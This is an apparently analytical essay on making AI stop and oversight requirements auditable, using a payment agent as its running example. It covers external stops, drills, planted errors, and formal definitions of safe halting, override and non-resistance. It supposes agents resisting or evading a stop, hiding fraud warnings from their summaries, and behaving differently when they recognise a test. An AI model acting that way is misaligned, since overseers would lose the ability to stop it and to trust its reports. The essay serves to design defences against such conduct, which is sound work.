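An inspector can test an external stop under harsher conditions than they can test a model's willingness to obey. For an agent that pays invoices, the company would set up a copy of the payment system with no real money in it and instruct the agent to keep paying whatever anyone tells it. The inspector would then revoke the agent's access and check whether any more payments reach the simulated bank. Because the agent has been told to resist, the result depends much less on its motives. The agent could still hold back if it recognised the test. A more capable successor might also find a way around the stop that this agent missed, so the company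 would have to repeat the test with each new model.

An external stop can leave a batch of payments half finished. A cooperative agent could complete the current payment and list the ones still pending. The accountant could therefore send the agent a stop command first and set its access to end automatically ten seconds later, whether or not it had replied.

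## Which wordings can be audited and how formal definitions could sharpen them

An inspector has six main ways to check whether a company can stop its payment agent. She can read the documents, watch a demonstration, run an unannounced drill, plant errors, inspect the logs, or ask outsiders whether the activity has ended.

### What each kind of inspection shows

Reading the documents takes the least effort. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers, including a manual on how to interrupt the system. The manual shows that somebody designed a procedure, but the procedure may not work. The manual's writer may also have lacked information. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a firm that builds on another company's model may not get the technical details it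 needs, and it cannot control when that company updates the model.

In a live demonstration, the accountant stops the agent while the inspector watches. This proves that the stop can work, but the company has had time to prepare and will probably choose its most experienced employee.

An unannounced drill also measures how long a stop takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides the delay into three parts: from an agent's action to an automatic alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. Suppose the inspector submits a fraudulent test invoice at 3:00 on a Friday afternoon. The alarm sounds at 3:02, the accountant opens it at 3:40, and the agent loses its bank access at 3:41. Of the 41 minutes, 38 were spent waiting for the accountant, so a faster stop button would hardly help. A drill with only one alarm may still be too easy a test, because people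 could take longer to review each alarm during a surge.

Planted errors test whether people notice mistakes. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode. For example, an insulin system would propose an unsuitable dose, which the doctor would have to spot and correct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

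AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because an error planted in real use could cause harm. But a test environment doesn't reproduce the workload of a benefits official who has 400 real flags to get through. A compromise would be to put invented claimants in her ordinary queue and block the software from acting on their cases.

Logs show what people did over months. AESIA wants each system to record the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes checking how often overseers reject or correct outputs, why they do so, and how long they spend. It adds that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, so someone also has to read individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the outputs that overseers accepted, because any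 errors they missed will be among those outputs.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording when each defect in an AI's work was found. If a company knows of 40 defects in work that people reviewed, and 30 were found only after the review, the reviewers caught 10 of the 40. This gives a catch rate without deliberately planting defects, but it leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

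Finally, the inspector can ask the bank whether any payments arrived after the stop, and the cloud company whether any of the agent's programs are still running. The agent's own log is not enough if the agent can write to it. Independent records are the best evidence that activity has stopped, but the inspector needs a legal right to see them.

### How the main wordings perform

The table applies the four tests of enforceability to the main formulations from law and research.

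| Wording | Would two inspectors agree? | Can they observe the deciding fact? | Is a party named? | Is there a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operators must be able to switch the system off" | No: "off" has several meanings | No: nobody has to demonstrate it | No: "operator" can cover several firms | No: the clause has none |
| EU AI Act, Art. 14(4)(d): override | Partly: on the button, but not on whether people can use it well | Partly: the button is visible, but attention is not | Yes: the provider | Yes: fines, once the rules apply |
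| EU AI Act, Art. 14(4)(e): halt in a safe state | No: the Act does not define "safe state" | Partly: a log can show a halt | Yes: the provider | Yes: fines, once the rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Art. 26(5): suspend use | Partly: they may dispute when the deployer had "reason to consider" a risk | Yes: emails and logs have dates | Yes: the deployer | Yes: fines, once the rules apply |
| UN Regulation 79: steering override | Yes: it limits the force to 50 newtons | Yes: an instrument records the force | Yes: the manufacturer | Yes: a car that fails gets no approval |
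| Machinery Regulation: emergency stop | Mostly: standards supply the detail | Yes: they can time the stop | Yes: the manufacturer | Yes: the manufacturer may not sell a machine that fails |
| US controls on insulin controllers: fallback | Partly: the FDA settles many details case by case | Yes: test records show the sequence | Yes: the manufacturer | Yes: a stricter approval process |
| EU trading rules: kill function | Mostly: "immediately" has no number | Yes: exchanges record every order | Yes: the investment firm | Yes: regulators can fine it |
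| SB 1047 (vetoed): full shutdown | Partly: "controlled" and "promptly" are vague | Yes: they can check each copy and training run | Yes: the developer | Partly: fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill): shutdown | Partly: it does not define "shut down" | Partly: verification follows an order, with no drill before it | Yes: the covered company | Partly: firms have 30 days to cure a defect |
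| Corrigibility | No: it depends on what the system is attempting | No: they cannot see an attempt to deceive | No: it is a research definition | No: it is a research definition |
| Shutdown instructability | Partly: on obedience, but not on vigilance | Partly: they can see a stop, but not what is truly good for the overseer | No: it is a research definition | No: it is a research definition |

Most of the legal wordings name a responsible party and carry a sanction. When they fall short, it is usually because inspectors could reach different verdicts or would have too little to observe, and better drafting can improve both. The wordings that do best cover one kind of product and one kind of danger. Although a general AI law cannot copy the figure of 50 newtons, it can follow the same form by specifying a quantity, a limit and a way to measure it.

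### Standards that could supply the detail

The European standard on human oversight began as a single draft, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), which also covered logging and transparency. AESIA's guide of December 2025 still describes it that way, but the standards bodies have since split it into three parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now numbered prEN 18229-1, covers only logging and went out for comment in May. Transparency is now in Part 2.

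Human oversight is now covered in Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents covers several points that Article 14 leaves open, with separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, on testing for automation bias, and on "safe state transition". Another section, on keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent, could settle what "separately" means in paragraph 5. The section on reaction time comes under risk management, which suggests that each provider will work out a time from its own risk scenarios, without a common limit.

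The final text may differ a good deal from the draft. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January. That standard still appeared in July, so a failed vote need not cause a long delay. But a draft gives providers no presumption of compliance, and the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

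ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Under TS 8200, an AI system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller, which may be a person or another system, and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system that cannot receive or execute such instructions is in an "out of control state".

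TS 8200 defines a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", but someone still has to decide which consequences are unwanted. Its definition of an unsafe state is more useful because it covers every state that is not safe, including uncertain ones. A provider that cannot tell whether a halted system is safe therefore has to treat it as unsafe.

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 and defines human oversight as human control and monitoring of AI systems. It became a draft international standard in November 2025 and was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Since it offers guidance, it is unlikely to give inspectors firm limits. Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that a separate international standard on logging was further along and had reached its final draft.

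### "Halt in a safe state"

A checkable version of this phrase needs a list of permitted operating states (*P*), a list of acceptable end states (*L*) and a time limit (*T*):

*If a stop signal arrives in any state in P, the system is in a state in L from time T until an authorised restart.*

The payment agent might have five permitted operating states: idle, reading invoices, submitting a payment, waiting for the bank, and running a second program. Its list of end states could have a single entry, which requires that no program the agent started has access to the bank, every payment is complete or on hold, and the log is intact. *T* might be 60 seconds.

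In the earlier example, the accountant stopped the agent at 3:00. The agent would have failed at 3:01 because the second program still had access and the scheduled payments were not on hold. The inspector would not have had to wait for any money to leave. The requirement to stay in the end state also rules out a program that shuts down for five minutes and then restarts itself.

TS 8200 advises that each state in such a list should be meaningful to the business, last long enough for a test, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and be reachable by defined operations. It also defines an "atomic operation" as one that the system is guaranteed to perform either in full or not at all. If submitting a payment is atomic, a stop signal cannot leave the payment half made.

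Testing alone cannot verify a requirement that covers "any state". If the inspector halts the agent 20 times in each of the five states without a failure, the result supports only a claim that fewer than about 3 percent of such halts fail. Engineers would have to establish the rest of the requirement from the design, which is feasible if a conventional program outside the model carries out the stop. TS 8200 similarly treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that provides the AI and one that provides the control.

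> *Illustrative clause.* When a stop signal arrives in any permitted operating state, the system and every program it has started shall reach an end state listed in the Annex within [60 seconds]. They shall remain in a listed end state until a named person authorises a restart.

Lawmakers would still have to set the time limits and decide who writes the lists. A provider that wrote its own list could include "the program is paused" and leave the payments scheduled. Lawmakers would also have to decide who may send the signal. In the recruitment example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a recruiter can ignore the AI's evaluation of an applicant, but only the people who monitor the whole system or its legal compliance can stop the evaluation tool. This prevents one recruiter from halting everyone's work, but the recruiter may be the first to see the problem. The law would also have to cover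 systems with too many operating states to list. It could forbid such a system from entering any state that its provider has not listed and tested.

### "Effective override"

A checkable version of this phrase requires overseers to reject a stated share of wrong outputs at their real workload. It also needs a limit on how many correct outputs they reject, because an official who rejected every fraud flag would catch all the false ones:

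*d ≥ D and f ≤ F*

As in the formula for the override rate, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that overseers reject, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they reject. *D* and *F* are the legal limits.

Suppose *D* is 80 percent and the inspector adds 100 false flags to the official's queue, five a day for 20 working days. If the official must reject at least 80 of them to pass, an official whose true rate is exactly 80 percent would still fail about 44 percent of the time by chance. If the inspector instead wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 80 percent, the official must reject at least 87. The lower threshold exposes claimants to more risk of a mistaken pass, and the higher one exposes the agency to more risk of a mistaken failure.

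The choice of errors matters even more. Beck and colleagues' participants would have passed a test of typing errors but failed one that required them to apply definitions. The inspector should therefore choose the errors, preferably from the system's past mistakes.

> *Illustrative clause.* The deployer's overseers, while handling their usual caseload, shall reject at least [80] percent of the wrong outputs that the authority has planted and no more than [10] percent of correct outputs. The provider shall supply the means to plant such outputs without affecting real people.

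The clause puts the main duty on the deployer, which decides how many flags an official must review in a day. Lawmakers would have to set both percentages and the mix of errors, and say how sure the inspector must be. They should also decide whether the result applies to each official or to the agency as a whole. An agency-wide result is fairer because it gives the agency less reason to blame an official for a workload the agency chose.

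### "Does not resist"

A rule against resistance could require that the system's actions not affect whether a stop signal is sent or takes effect. The second condition is easier to check, because an inspector can send a signal and confirm from outside the system that the activity has ended.

Carey and Everitt define a weaker form of obedience that covers only the stop requests a person would actually make. Suppose the accountant stops the agent only when she suspects fraud. An agent that obeys all of those requests meets the weaker definition, even if it would ignore any other stop request during the busy month-end run. An inspector should therefore also send stop signals at times when nobody would normally want a stop.

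A ban on influencing whether someone sends the stop signal cannot apply literally, because almost everything an agent does affects that decision. An agent that pays the wrong supplier is more likely to be stopped than one that does its work well. The law should allow an agent to influence the decision through the quality of its work and accurate reports, but not by hiding or inventing facts.

Carey and Everitt review a method called causal indifference, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the human's instruction while keeping the agent prepared to obey it. This would not be enough, because the method gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed. The agent could still leave a fraud warning out of a summary.

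A practical test compares two groups of overseers. Both review the same 200 batches of invoices, of which 20 contain a planted fraud. The first group has the complete records and stops 18 of the 20. The second group has only the agent's summaries and stops 3. Relying on the summaries leads the second group to make 15 fewer justified stops, a difference of 75 percentage points.

The inspector should compare the 180 honest batches separately. Otherwise an agent could hide 15 frauds and raise 15 false alarms, and the total number of stops would be the same for both groups.

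> *Illustrative clause.* A stop signal shall take effect within the time limit whatever the system does, even when testers have instructed it to prevent the stop. Overseers who rely on the system's reports shall correctly decide whether to stop or continue as often as overseers with complete records, to within [5] percentage points, both for faulty cases and for faultless cases.

Lawmakers would have to decide how large a difference to allow. Two people with identical records sometimes disagree, so even an honest system would fail if the limit were zero. With only 20 faulty batches, one decision shifts the result by five percentage points, so a real test would need many more batches. The law would also have to specify what counts as complete records, since nobody can read everything a busy agent has done.

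### The argument for using such definitions

The case for writing these definitions into law rests on five premises:

1. A stop requirement should tell a provider what to build and an inspector what to test before anyone gets hurt. Few people would dispute this.
2. The present phrases do not do this. Two recruitment firms can choose opposite end states for a halted ranking and both call theirs safe.
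3. The definitions replace a disputed judgment with a fact, such as whether a payment was on hold at 3:01 or how many planted errors an official rejected. Inspectors may still argue about whether the test was fair, but that is a narrower argument.
4. A system that passes is less likely to do harm. This is most convincing for the halt, because a program without access to the bank cannot make new payments. It is plausible for override as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. It is weakest for non-resistance, since an agent may behave differently when nobody is testing it.
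5. Somebody will choose the numbers anyway. The AI Act already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined in advance, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks them which probabilistic thresholds they chose and why. If the law sets no limit, each provider sets its own.

If all five premises hold, lawmakers should prefer the formal definitions to the current wording. The argument succeeds for halting and, with careful tests, for override. The fourth premise is weak for non-resistance, so that definition should serve only as a minimum, alongside an external stop that works without the system's cooperation.

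### False precision, gaming, obsolescence and cost

A precise threshold, such as a catch rate of 80 percent, can suggest more knowledge than anyone has, because no scientific finding makes that number the right one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that thresholds for effective oversight are hard to set when there is no ground truth for "safe enough" and the result depends on the technology, the person and the setting.

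But setting a threshold partly means deciding how much harm to accept, and a number makes that decision visible. If 160 of the official's 400 daily flags are wrong, catching 80 percent of the errors still leaves 32 people a day falsely accused of fraud, and catching 90 percent leaves 16. Claimants can challenge a number like that more easily than the word "effective". The agency should publish the test results and the kinds of error tested, so that nobody mistakes passing the test for proof of safety.

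Companies will also try to pass the test without improving anything. An agency could lighten its officials' workload during the test month, or the officials could learn to recognise invented claimants. The inspector can compare the workload with previous months' logs, vary the planted cases and keep their timing secret. These measures will not prevent all gaming, but vague wording doesn't prevent it either, because a company can satisfy it just by producing a document.

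Rapid change is a stronger objection to specific numbers than to the form of the definitions. A 60-second limit may be too long for next year's payment agent, but the rule would still need a list of states and a time limit. A law could put the definition in its main text and the values in an annex that the regulator can amend. It could also require a new test whenever the provider changes the underlying model.

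The time required depends on the test. A hundred planted flags would take an official about 100 minutes over a month, plus the time to prepare them. Comparing two groups takes longer, because people have to read 200 batches twice, once from summaries and once from full records. A small firm could share a test with other firms that use the same product, as long as their overseers have similar workloads.

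Measuring oversight can also reduce costs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At 400 outputs a day, that is 157 reviews versus 118. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known which system was cheaper to oversee.

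### Whether the numbers belong in standards

Many European officials would reply that a law should state the aim and leave the numbers to technical standards. This is a good argument for leaving the time limits and the lists of end states to standards, because engineers know more than legislators about how fast a bank interface responds and can set different limits for recruitment software and medical devices.

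That argument is much less convincing for the share of errors that overseers must catch. This number determines how many people wrongly lose a benefit or a job interview, so setting it is as much a question of fairness as deciding what state a ranking is left in when it is halted. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so a number that appears only in a standard would not be binding.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by putting the definitions and default values in the law and letting a harmonised standard replace the technical values for a particular sector. The defaults would apply until the standard was ready. A poor default could cause harm, for example by making a medical device stop too quickly, so the law should exempt products that already have a tested fallback.

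### A model of penalties for failed oversight

A clear definition also affects how large a penalty has to be. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models the penalties that courts will enforce when human oversight of AI fails. It covers penalties that two companies set in a contract, so it does not predict the fines that regulators can impose under the AI Act.

Suppose a hospital buys scan readings from a firm that uses AI and promises that a skilled radiologist can overrule it. The hospital cannot see whether the radiologist has kept her skills. The firm can make its promise credible by agreeing to pay a multiple of the hospital's loss if a reading is wrong, because a firm without skilled staff would have to pay too often. But the hospital can prove only some of the failures. If it can prove half of them, the payment has to be twice the loss to compensate it on average. In Bauer's model,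 the smallest multiple that works is:

*m = 1 / (p × (1 − s))*

Here *p* is the chance of proving a failure if the hospital's checks are independent of the firm's AI, and *s* is the proportion by which that chance falls because both sides use similar AI models and make the same mistakes. If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.4, the multiple is 1/0.48, or about 2.1.

Courts may not enforce a payment that large. American courts tie agreed damages to the anticipated or actual loss, a multiple of 1. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and they have accepted a default interest rate four times the standard rate. Bauer assumes they would also accept a multiple of 4 to protect human oversight, but only where such promises already work in the market.

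This assumption makes expectations self-fulfilling. In the model's main English scenario, if companies expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, enough promises work for the multiple to rise to 4, but if they expect less, the multiple falls to 1 and the promises lose their value. A long and deep withdrawal of insurance could push the market below this tipping point, and restoring the insurance would not be enough for the market to recover.

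The proof checker Lean has verified the part of the mathematics behind this lack of recovery, but it cannot verify the legal assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserving human skill as a legitimate interest. Bauer chose the inputs to fit legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data. Other choices give a tipping point from about 1.6 to 2.2, so the figure of 1.77 is best treated as an illustration. Companies can also avoid the penalty rule by writing the payment as a price adjustment, so the harm from a strict court can be no greater than the cost of redrafting. The paper discloses that Bauer manages a compliance firm.

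The formula for *m* is more useful than the prediction about courts. Bauer writes that a regulator can't verify the ability to override any better than a client can, but planted errors would let either of them measure it. If a contract defined failure as missing more than a fifth of planted errors, the hospital could prove a breach far more often. With *s* at zero, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers *m* from 2 to about 1.1. Because *m* stays above 1 unless the hospital can prove every failure, a contractual penalty would still fall short in an American court, and a public fine would have to make up the difference.
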